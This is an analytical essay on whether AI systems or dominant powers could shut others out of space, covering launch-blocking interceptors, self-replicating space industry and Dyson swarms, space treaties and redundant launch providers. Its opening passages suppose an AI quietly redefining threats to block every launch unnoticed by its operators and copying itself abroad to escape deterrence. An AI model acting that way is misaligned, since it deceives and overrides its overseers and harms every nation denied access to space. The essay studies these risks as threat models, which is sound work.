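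The shield is nevertheless the likelier way for an AI to get control of these weapons, because commanders who want to stop fast-burning missiles have a strong reason to let software decide when to fire. Lair and colleagues warn that a system designed to fire within 15 seconds of a missile's launch would leave practically no time for a decision, and might attack peaceful space launches or research rockets by mistake. An AI that already had permission to fire at missiles could use the same hardware to block launches by changing what it counted as a threat. Its operators might not learn of the change until it destroyed a satellite launcher. Mistakes would also matter little to an AI that meant to stop every rocket, since it would not have to tell a satellite launcher from a missile, and each false alarm would waste only an interceptor.

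AI could also make interceptors much cheaper. The American Physical Society used traditional military prices of $32 million to $54 million per tonne for hardware and launch, or $19 million to $32 million for each interceptor with its satellite. SpaceX planned to spend about $3 million per tonne on its first 12,000 Starlink satellites. At that price, an interceptor with its satellite would cost about $2 million, and 1,200 of them would cost less than $3 billion. AI-run factories might reach such prices even for complicated weapons. But the countries under blockade might have AI-run factories too, and anti-satellite missiles are simpler to build than interceptors.

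An AI might also be harder to deter. A government has cities and citizens to lose, and its leaders usually want to survive. An AI could keep copies of itself in several countries and might not mind losing any one of them. But an AI with goals would still want to avoid a war that destroyed the chip factories, power stations and launch pads it needed to pursue them. Governments could threaten these facilities as long as the AI depended on Earth, but they would have to know which ones it used and be willing to destroy ones that their own people relied on. A small group in command of an obedient AI would be easier to threaten, because its members would have to live somewhere that could be attacked.

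## Could a head start put the solar system's resources out of reach?

An actor with a large enough head start in space could take most of the solar system's resources without blocking anyone else's launches. For this to happen within a human lifetime, machines in space would have to build more machines quickly and with little help from Earth, and rivals would have to start late. Nobody has built such machines, so any timetable for them is conjecture.

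### Machines that build more machines

A self-replicating industry is a set of mines, factories and robots that can make more of everything it contains. If it doubles at regular intervals, its starting size has little effect on how long it takes to reach a given size. To turn the whole of Mercury (3.3 × 10²³ kg) into equipment, an industry that starts with a million tonnes (10⁹ kg) must grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁴, or about 48 doublings. That takes four years at one doubling a month, or 48 years at one a year.

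Starting with 1,000 tonnes rather than a million would add only ten doublings. It would also be far easier to arrange, since it would take ten Starship loads of 100 tonnes each rather than 10,000 loads.

The doubling time matters much more, and estimates of it range from weeks to centuries. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson guesses that physical capital could double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work, and perhaps every few weeks at the limits of technology. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) recounts a much more cautious design for a self-copying probe, published by Robert Freitas in 1980, which needed 500 years to make one copy, mostly because it gathered its fusion fuel slowly. At that rate, 48 doublings would take 24,000 years.

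An industry in space that can make nearly everything it needs may still grow slowly. Suppose 1% of the mass of each new machine has to come from Earth because the industry can't make computer chips. Doubling a million tonnes of equipment would then require 10,000 tonnes of deliveries, nearly four times what the world launched in 2025, and the next doubling would require 20,000. Launch capacity would soon limit growth, and whoever made the chips could stop it by withholding them.

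### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg produced the best-known plan for growth on this scale. They studied how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and concluded that it should first build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Mercury would supply the material because it is rich in metal and close to the Sun.

The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. Factories in orbit turn the rock into thin reflective collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury so the machines can dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors arrives at Mercury as usable energy, a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and half of the material is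 suitable for collectors. They also allow five years to turn each load of rock into collectors in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, energy is hardly a constraint. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9,000 watts, of which about 300 go into lifting rock. Another square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kg and needs twice that much rock. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so lifting the rock for the second collector takes 71 megajoules, which the first supplies in less than three days. Over five years, the first collector could lift enough rock for nearly 700 more.

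A rough calculation supports the timetable. If everything the machines launch in one five-year period is working by the start of the next, six periods would multiply the original square kilometre by about 10¹⁷, more than the factor of 4 × 10¹⁶ needed for a complete swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury completely would take 31 years and 85 days. Most of the planet's mass would leave in the last four years, so Mercury would look almost untouched for most of the project.

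The weakest part of the plan is heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay that examines the plan's physics, points out that energy beamed to Mercury has to leave again, and that a body can radiate more power only by getting hotter:

P = σAT⁴

P is the power Mercury radiates, A is its surface area, T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is a physical constant. If the swarm sent the Sun's entire output to Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 K, but even the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 K. If every joule spent on lifting came with another joule of heat, the work would take more than 50 years with the surface kept at 4,000 K, and about 850 years at 2,000 K, near the melting point of rock.

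This objection rules out the 31-year timetable but probably not the swarm, because a swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's material would make iron sheets half a millimetre thick, but they say the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame. The film alone would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Machines could lift that much in about 22 years with the surface at only 1,000 K, on the same assumption about waste heat. They could also use asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are small and spread out. The asteroid belt contains about seven times the mass of the film, though the frames and power equipment would need material too.

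### What a few years' lead would be worth

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, uses a version of this plan to argue that one actor could take control of humanity's future at any of three stages. First, an actor might dominate Earth with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody did, one might dominate the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If several powers still shared the Sun's energy, they would compete for the rest of the galaxy.

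Stone expects the first two stages to decide nearly everything, with odds of roughly 70% for Earth and 30% for the solar system. An expedition to the nearest star would probably take around a century. A rival who stayed behind to build a swarm could interfere with the lasers propelling the expedition, then send out better probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that six hours of a complete swarm's output could launch probes to about 760 million galaxies, if each probe delivered a self-copying machine weighing only 30 grams. With 500-tonne machines, it would take 11,400 years.

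The owner would have an overwhelming advantage in energy well before finishing the swarm. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, and a partial swarm that turned a third of that into useful power would supply about six billion times what humanity uses now. Stone gives 700 million times, which appears to be too low by a factor of about ten. An industry that had built a thousandth of the swarm would also have completed most of the doublings it needed, with only ten left.

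A first-mover advantage is a lead that grows or lasts because its holder started earlier. If two industries begin at the same size and grow at the same rate, but one starts L years before the other, the leader will always have

R = 2^(L/d)

times as much equipment, where d is the doubling time in years.

| Doubling time | 6 months' lead | 1 year's lead | 4 years' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 64 times as much | 4,100 times | 280 trillion times |
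| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | 1.07 times | 1.15 times | 1.7 times |

A late starter would have to multiply its initial investment by this same ratio to catch up. Stone estimates that the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. If the leader had initially spent $500 million, a rival who noticed four years later would need $40 billion. The United States could afford that, as it is less than a twentieth of its annual military budget. But at 2025 launch prices, $40 billion would send only 10,000 tonnes to low orbit, with nothing left for the equipment, and Stone doubts that anyone could build and launch that much in time.

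The ratio between the two industries' sizes stays constant while both grow, and it becomes permanent when nothing is left to claim. With a doubling time of one year and a one-year lead, the leader would end up with two-thirds of Mercury. With a doubling time of one month, the same lead would give it all but one four-thousandth of the planet. A head start shuts others out only if growth is very fast or the lead is long.

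Even a completed swarm might not be secure. A newcomer could build closer to the Sun and leave the older collectors in its shadow. Stone expects rivals would then keep building closer in until the heat became too great, which would favour whoever had the most heat-resistant design over whoever arrived first. The leader might prevent this by destroying the newcomer's machines, but that would be a use of force, as in a blockade.

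### Could growth on Earth settle the contest first?

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. It would then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Under ordinary exponential growth this can't happen, because an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson argues that AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, since output could pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output. A simple formula for this is

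Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, k is a constant and t is time. Suppose two economies that don't trade with each other start at 60 and 40. By the time the formula sends the larger one to infinity, the smaller has only tripled, to 120. No real economy becomes infinite, but the larger one could still leave the other far behind before it reached any physical limit.

The leader would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise that to about 70% if it did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain. The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, and Forethought treats that spread as the most serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's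 factories and workers are, so the new robots might be built mainly in other countries.

In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if AI made the leader progress a hundred times faster, its secrets would not leak a hundred times faster. This argument is good if the followers have only human spies and engineers, but weaker if they have capable AI systems, which could study a stolen design as quickly as the leader produced the next one.

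Technology would probably spread less easily beyond Earth than on it. The foreign factories Davidson describes would help other countries keep up because they already exist, but nobody has factories on the Moon. The first ones there will belong to whoever can reach it, and for now that favours the United States.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), simulates competition between two economies 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs the follower caught up, and in about half the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These proportions are weaker evidence about the real world than they seem, because in about five-eighths of the runs the randomly chosen settings made a lead in AI self-reinforcing from the start, and those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

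When Sytsma let the follower respond only after the leader was five times as rich, even the strongest countermeasures prevented a hundredfold gap in just 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing AI progress, compared with 93% of the cases without it. The model doesn't include war, alliances or resources in space, but its results suggest that a country waiting for clear proof of a rival's runaway lead might wait too long.

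Resources in space could make such a lead permanent. Suppose a country produced 90% of world output because its technology was better. Once it had no more discoveries to make, others could copy its technology and catch up. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, the others would have only a tenth of the energy and metal even after learning everything it knew. Davidson is less sure that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the resources, since other countries would see the danger and claim some for themselves.

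In a reply to Stone, Davidson guesses that an actor could win a decisive advantage on Earth before space mattered, because Earth's economy still has so much room to grow. The energy figures support this. Humanity could double its energy use about 13 times before it matched all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A swarm of solar panels in space that started at one square kilometre and grew at the same pace would need 13 doublings just to supply what humanity uses today, and another 13 to match the sunlight reaching Earth. An actor that was losing on Earth could therefore hope to win in space only if its rivals left it alone for a long time.

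Stone answers that a weaker country might deliberately invest in space while the leaders were busy competing on Earth. Forethought's November podcast raises a similar possibility, that an American lead in space might make up for China pulling ahead in industry on Earth. The strategy makes sense only if the country can protect its space industry while that industry is small. Stone also concedes that a large advantage in intelligence might outweigh a large advantage in energy, so a swarm run by a merely capable AI could lose to a superintelligence on Earth.

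### Would rivals wait, and would they notice?

One critic of Stone's model argued that a gap of a year or more would never arise. A country with machines that could copy themselves in space would also have them on Earth, and every other country with the technology would rush to use it. The critic compared waiting a year while rivals doubled every month to the United States deciding not to grow for a century.

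This is a strong argument against long leads between equals, but short leads are still possible. Two AI developers could be six months apart without either choosing to wait, and at one doubling a month, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 64. Countries might also hold back for reasons unrelated to technology. For example, they might agree to pause settlement, and one of them might gain a lead by cheating.

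Secrecy could lengthen a lead. Stone suggests that a company could pass off the early stages as asteroid mining, turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. If 1,000 tonnes of equipment were enough to start, launching it might not attract much attention, since SpaceX could call the ten flights a mining mission. Hiding what the equipment built would be harder, because a collector that absorbs sunlight has to give off heat, and astronomers already use infrared telescopes to find dark asteroids by their warmth.

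The company would also have to develop the technology in secret, and most of it does not exist. Another critic compared today's work on extracting materials in space to a medieval blacksmith's forge, and a factory that could take over the asteroid belt to a modern car plant. Closing that gap quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret. Advanced AI might do much of the design work in secret, but somebody would still have to test mining robots in low gravity, where vacuum, dust and radiation would break many of them.

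Rivals who did notice could attack the leader's collectors, which would be large, thin and easy to damage, or cut off whatever it still needed from Earth, without having to match its investment. Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of the analysis. They matter most in the early years, when the leader has a few thousand tonnes of machinery in space and its owners, offices and launch sites are all on the ground.

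### Scarce places near home

A race for the solar system would probably begin on the Moon, where some sites are much better than others. *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun*, an investors' newsletter, describes the advantages of the south pole, which has ice in permanently shadowed craters and almost continuous sunlight on some ridges. The ice could supply drinking water, oxygen and rocket propellant.

The sunlit ridges are valuable because night on most of the Moon lasts about two weeks. A base that used 100 kilowatts would have to store about 35,000 kilowatt-hours to get through it. Batteries that hold 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would weigh about 177 tonnes, or nearly two full Starship loads. A base on a well-lit ridge would need only a small fraction of that storage. The ridges are narrow, and solar panels on them cast long shadows because the Sun is always near the horizon, so a few bases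 could occupy the best of them.

Companies and governments are already making plans for the Moon. In August 2026 Elon Musk told investors that SpaceX intended to build satellite factories there (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Starship would carry robots to the Moon to assemble Starmind satellites, which SpaceX would launch from the lunar surface (Loupia, 2026, *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune*). SpaceX is also competing for $10 billion in NASA contracts to build a lunar base (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*). None of these factories exists yet, and Musk announced the plan just after SpaceX reported a $542 million quarterly loss on its launch business.

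If the factories worked, SpaceX would have to launch less mass from Earth, which is one of the first-mover advantages that Forethought lists. Launching a million 3-tonne Starmind satellites from Earth would take 30,000 Starship flights. If the Moon supplied 95% of their mass as frames, solar panels and radiators, SpaceX would need to launch only the remaining 150,000 tonnes, or 1,500 loads. A competitor without a lunar factory would have to fly 20 times as often to keep up. SpaceX would still depend on Earth for chips.

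The podcast also lists better space robotics and more chances to try something, see what breaks and try again. The value of an early start depends on how often a company can try. Flights to the Moon take a few days and can leave in any month, so a latecomer could catch up fairly quickly. Good opportunities to fly to Mars come only every 26 months, so a company that started two opportunities earlier would have more than four years' extra experience, which a rival could not make up by spending more on rockets.

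Holding the best lunar sites would slow others down without keeping them off the Moon. A nuclear reactor would let a base survive the long night almost anywhere, and some asteroids also contain water. Relying on these alternatives might delay a rival by a few years. That delay would matter little if industry on the Moon doubled every five years, but if it doubled every month, the delay would probably determine who owned the rest of the solar system's resources.

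## What does space law forbid, and who would enforce it?

No country may own the Moon's sunlit ridges, or anywhere else in space. Countries and companies may use these places, but governments have never agreed how much use would amount to ownership. The law is clearer about launches. It forbids blocking other people's launches in almost all circumstances, but it allows most of the weapons that could block them. No court or police force can make a major space power obey any of these rules.

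### What governments agreed in 1967

The basic law of space is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. More than 110 countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. The Americans and Soviets negotiated it during their race to the Moon, when neither knew who would win, so each had reason to give up its own claims if the other did the same.

Article I makes space "free for exploration and use by all States without discrimination of any kind". This does not oblige anyone to sell a launch, so the United States broke no treaty when it refused to launch the Symphonie satellite for commercial use. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of any part of space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation, or any other means.

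Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit. The treaty's prohibitions also don't cover weapons that only pass through space, as IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, points out. Long-range nuclear missiles therefore remained legal, and neither superpower would have signed a treaty that banned them.

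The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate there, but a state must authorise and continually supervise them and is responsible for what they do.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with others' peaceful activities. The states they consult have no veto. Any country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

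### Who may claim an orbit or mine the Moon?

In December 1976, Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and other countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above their territory. Their Bogotá Declaration argued that this orbit exists only because of Earth's gravity, which made it a natural resource of the countries below and not part of outer space. They could argue this because the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define where space begins. But every satellite depends on Earth's gravity, so the same argument would have ended free access to low orbit too. None of the claimants could launch anything to geostationary orbit, and the countries that could went on using it without their permission.

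The 1979 Moon Agreement tried to settle who would benefit from mining. It called the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and committed its members to set up an international system to manage mining once it became feasible. Countries that could reach the Moon would have had to share the proceeds with countries that couldn't, and would have got little in return. American enthusiasts for space settlement lobbied the Senate against it, and neither superpower signed. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it today, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

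The United States took the opposite approach in a 2015 law that lets Americans own and sell whatever they extract in space. Congress specified that the law does not claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Russia, among others, has objected that governments can't grant rights to resources that belong to none of them.

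The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon, also accept that mining need not count as appropriation. Eight countries signed them in 2020, and 70 had signed by July 2026, according to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon*. The accords are not a treaty, and China and Russia have refused to sign them. Those two countries are planning a lunar research station with their own partners.

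Under the accords, a country working on the Moon can announce a "safety zone" and ask others to coordinate with it before entering. Such zones can help protect equipment. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from an old American probe in 1969, its exhaust blasted the probe with dust. But safety zones around the best ice and sunlight could also keep latecomers out, even if no one claimed to own the ground. China has not agreed to respect these zones.

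A United Nations working group is trying to write principles that both camps could accept. Its chair, Steven Freeland, said in April 2026 that the group hoped to reach consensus by 2027, according to an automatic transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group still has much to settle. Freeland and Ahmed's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025) still had brackets around "exclusively" in the phrase "exclusively peaceful purposes". The Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) adds that countries disagreed about what a space resource is, how to share the benefits and what role companies should have. Even if the group succeeds, it will produce only recommendations.

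### Orbits for whoever files first

Satellites need radio frequencies, and countries coordinate these through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. A company asks its own government to file a plan with the ITU, which publishes it. Anyone who files later for frequencies that might interfere has to coordinate with those who filed earlier, so filing early is an advantage.

The filer normally has seven years to start using the frequencies. Since 2019, the owner of a large constellation has also had to launch a tenth of it within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all of it within 14. SpaceX's reported deadlines for Starmind seem to follow the same schedule.

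Filing for an orbital position costs far less than building a satellite, which encourages governments to ask for more positions than they need. In the late 1980s Tonga, with a population of about 100,000, filed for 16 geostationary positions. It kept about half a dozen after other countries protested, and rented some of them out.

Recent requests are much larger. In December 2025 a Chinese institute filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. SpaceX plans a million Starmind satellites and another 100,000 for communications, and Blue Origin plans 51,600. Together these plans total about 1.35 million satellites, or 85 times as many as were working in August 2026. Most will probably never be launched, but a newcomer may still have to plan around them.

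An early filing gives priority over frequencies but doesn't reserve an altitude. Nobody allocates physical room in low orbit, so a company can exclude others from a range of altitudes by filling it. Other countries could argue that this is appropriation "by means of use or occupation" under Article II, though no court has ruled on the question. Researchers in China already describe Starlink in such terms. An opinion piece in The Space Review arguing for American leadership says a leaked Chinese presentation called Starlink a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons to destroy it. Starlink crowds low orbit but doesn't block launches.

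In the 1980s the equatorial countries' campaign did win a concession from the ITU's members, who reserved at least one geostationary position, with frequencies, for every country, including those with no satellites. They have made no such reservation in low orbit.

### Would shutting others out be illegal?

| Action | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell launches | Legal under space law |
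| Shooting down another country's peaceful launches | Illegal, except in self-defence or with UN Security Council approval |
| Filling orbits with debris to block others | Almost certainly illegal |
| Putting conventional interceptors in orbit | Legal |
| Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit | Illegal |
| Building a base on the Moon to launch debris at Earth orbit | Illegal, but hard to distinguish from a mine |
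| Mining the Moon or an asteroid | Disputed |
| Collecting most of the Sun's light | No agreed rule |

A launch blockade would violate the free access that Article I guarantees, and shooting down rockets would also break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. At UN talks in July 2026, the Philippines reaffirmed its view that this ban applies in space, according to its space agency, PhilSA (2026). Whoever ran the blockade would probably claim self-defence, since a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like one carrying a weapon. That claim would be weak if the blockade stopped every launch regardless of cargo.

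The Security Council can legally forbid launches. Since 2009, its resolutions have banned North Korea from any launch that uses ballistic missile technology, which in practice covers every satellite launch. North Korea has put satellites in orbit three times since then. Governments could also agree by treaty to an irrevocable pause on settling space. That treaty would bind only its members, so using force against anyone else who tried to leave Earth would still be illegal.

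An armed constellation would be legal until it fired. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from basing missile defences in space, but the United States withdrew in 2002 and nothing has replaced the treaty. A country that fears a blockade has its best chance to stop one while the constellation is still incomplete, but at that stage the builder is acting legally and an attack on the interceptors would probably be an unlawful use of force. The law would favour the threatened country only after the constellation fired, when that country might already have lost its rockets.

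By contrast, Article IV bans weapons on the Moon whether or not anyone uses them. Article XII opens lunar stations to visits by other countries, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Inspectors might therefore find out whether a machine for throwing rock into space was aimed at a factory or at low orbit. But they would first have to reach the Moon, and the right to inspect does not cover stations in orbit.

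A Dyson swarm is the hardest case. Its owner could argue that it had claimed no territory, that the collectors were its own property under Article VIII, and that using sunlight is not the same as owning the Sun. Other countries could answer that using nearly all the sunlight would deprive them of the equal access promised in Article I. They would have the better argument once little sunlight was left, but the first square kilometre of collectors would take nothing that anyone would miss, and no rule sets the point at which acceptable use becomes appropriation.

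Taking Mercury apart for materials raises the same problem. The American law sets no limit on how much a company may extract, though Congress was surely not thinking of whole planets. A company that owns what it extracts can be compared to a fishing crew that owns its catch, but the comparison fails if the company takes the whole planet, because fishing leaves the sea in place.

Diplomacy might be too slow to settle the matter. The UN working group has a five-year plan to agree on non-binding principles. A space industry that doubled every month could use up Mercury in less time. If it doubled every year, it would grow only 32-fold in five years, and governments would have decades to respond.

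### Who answers for an AI that acts alone?

An AI can't sign a treaty or pay damages, but a state may have to answer for what the AI does. Suppose SpaceX let an AI manage Starlink and the AI deliberately crowded out a competitor's satellites. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, the United States would be responsible for the company's activities, and arguing that no human had ordered the manoeuvres would be a poor defence.

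Compensation would be harder to get. The 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, regardless of fault. If an AI hacked a satellite and crashed it into a town, the state that launched the satellite would have to pay. For damage in space, the victim has to prove fault by the state or by people for whom it is responsible. If an AI passed every reasonable test and then did something nobody expected, it is unclear who would be at fault. The victim might argue that the state had failed to provide the "continuing supervision" that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires, but nobody has defined that phrase for a satellite network that manoeuvres every two minutes without human approval.

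The convention also covers only death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. A country could claim for a rocket that an AI destroyed, but not for the far greater loss of never launching because it knew the launch would fail, or of finding all the good asteroids taken.

The law is less clear about machines that their owners didn't launch or no longer control. Suppose an AI-run factory on the Moon builds other factories from local rock, and they build more. Nobody launched the later machines from Earth, and perhaps no government registered them. As long as a company controls them, its state remains responsible. The treaties don't provide for a spacecraft that nobody controls, because there was no need to in 1967. If the AI stopped obeying the company, lawyers could still argue that the state had authorised the original factory and should have supervised it better.

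States have made no more progress with AI weapons in general. UN talks on them ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks but no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). No treaty written specifically for AI weapons would therefore stop a country from letting an AI decide when its orbital interceptors fire, though the country would still be responsible if they hit a peaceful rocket.

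### Which rules have governments kept?

Governments have kept some of these rules for decades. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. Thirteen months earlier, an American nuclear test in space called Starfish Prime had disabled satellites belonging to all three. As far as anyone knows, no country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit either. That promise was easy to keep because missiles in silos are cheaper to maintain and easier to control than weapons in orbit.

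Rules that stopped suiting a major power have not lasted as well. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty legally, with six months' notice, when it wanted defences the treaty prohibited. In 1979, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to ban anti-satellite weapons, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. China consulted nobody before its destructive anti-satellite test in 2007, despite Article IX, and faced no legal penalty.

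States have made only one formal claim for damage under the Liability Convention. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one destroyed each other in a collision in 2009, neither side made a claim.

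Treaties do sometimes restrain the powerful. In 1987, Congress refused to fund tests of Reagan's missile defences that went beyond the traditional reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union could not have enforced that reading, so the restraint depended on a legislature that could withhold funds from the president, which a dictator with a superintelligence would not face.

The Security Council can't easily act against a major space power, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft by the United States and Japan that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The following month the council rejected a Russian proposal to oppose weapons of any kind in space. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can't compel anyone to comply. In 2025 it voted 173 to 3 for greater openness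 about activities in space, with the United States, Israel and Ukraine against, according to the United Nations.

A separate UN working group on preventing an arms race in space has been meeting since April 2025 and will continue until 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its second year yielded "arguably very little", according to a Breaking Defense account summarised in Newsroom America's *UN Space Arms Talks Stall as Military Space Race Accelerates* (2026). Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, said there that the opposing sides appear to live in two different worlds. Both the United States and China are testing space weapons, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). Even the UN's discussions of keeping orbits usable are slow. In July, the Secure World Foundation reported that a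 working group on the subject could not agree on all of its work plan.

National regulators have more power, at least over companies they license. In January 2018 the American startup Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although the FCC had refused permission because it feared they were too small to track. Swarm paid $900,000 to settle the case. Governments are less eager to discipline a large company for breaking rules they dislike. In 2023 and 2024 an ITU board asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink's frequencies, to stop unauthorised Starlink terminals from working in Iran. Iranians kept using them to get round their government's censorship, and the ITU had no means of punishing anyone.

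The European Union wants more influence over foreign operators. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a Space Act with common rules on safety, resilience and environmental harm, according to the Council of the EU. The European Parliament's industry committee backed it by 72 votes to one in November 2026. The committee's version would let foreign companies rely on their own country's rules only if that country opened its market to Europeans, and only for four years at a time, with a possible one-year extension (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026)).

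The proposed EU Space Act is not yet law. In May, governments still disagreed about its scope, who would enforce it and how to treat satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). In December they rejected a third rewrite, according to the headline of SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026). Europe could use the act to threaten a dominant network with the loss of a market of about 450 million people, though the act wouldn't stop anyone from filling an orbit. The threat could work against a company that sells internet connections, but it would matter much less to an AI with its own industry beyond Earth and nothing to sell.

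## Which safeguards would keep access open?

Treaties can't restrain a power that nobody can punish, so access to space depends more on who owns and commands rockets and on what AI systems will refuse to do. Most proposed safeguards cost little compared with the harm of a blockade. Their main weakness is timing, since some take ten years or more to build and nearly all rely on governments that a dominant AI might already have defeated.

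### More than one way to reach orbit

A refusal to sell launches does little harm to a customer who can buy them elsewhere. American law already applies this idea to military satellites. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* commits the government, "to the maximum extent practicable", to sustaining at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can carry any national security payload.

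The rule doesn't cover commercial or scientific satellites, and it requires two rockets but not two companies. For about ten years from 2006, United Launch Alliance (ULA) was the military's only supplier and met the requirement with two rockets of its own. CSET warns that those rockets shared parts, so one fault could have grounded both. Congress could instead require rockets from several companies, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists.

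The two-rocket policy is now failing. On 15 November 2026, ULA's Vulcan failed about ten minutes into a mission to launch 40 Amazon satellites (Novelly, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, 2026). It was the first mission ULA had ever lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*. Weeks earlier, the Space Force had moved six national security launches from Vulcan to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). Blue Origin's New Glenn won't fly before January and hasn't yet qualified for national security missions.

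That leaves SpaceX, which is phasing out Falcon 9 in favour of Starship. *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026) summarises a Politico report that many military satellites aren't designed to fit on Starship. When the Space Force recently tried to book three future missions, SpaceX declined and no other company offered to fly them.

Spare rockets protect well against accidents. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the United States had so few alternatives to the Space Shuttle that the country's launch rate fell by about half and took three years to recover. If each of three rockets were out of service a fifth of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would be out together only 0.8% of the time, or about three days a year. But the outages may be related. Vulcan and New Glenn use the same engine, although ULA, based on early findings,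 blames Vulcan's fuel supply for the November failure. An AI attacking launch companies would try to ground all of them on the same day. Against an attacker, differences in how companies build and run their rockets matter more than the number of rockets.

A second launch supplier isn't very expensive. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Space Force assigned SpaceX five missions for $714 million and ULA two for $428 million, an average of $143 million and $214 million per mission. The missions differ, but at SpaceX's average price, ULA's two launches would have cost about $140 million less. That is roughly a tenth of the military's launch budget request for the year.

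The harder problem is how long new launch companies take to mature. CSET finds that a company needs about ten years to perform consistently and 15 to reach a large scale. Before Vulcan failed, Quilty Space, a market research firm quoted by Novelly, had already projected a shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030. New providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years, so ten new companies starting today would not fill the gap. The Space Force keeps adding candidates, most recently Impulse Space and Relativity Federal (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*). But Novelly found in *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows 'fragility' of national-security launch plans* (2026) that demand is growing faster than the competition.

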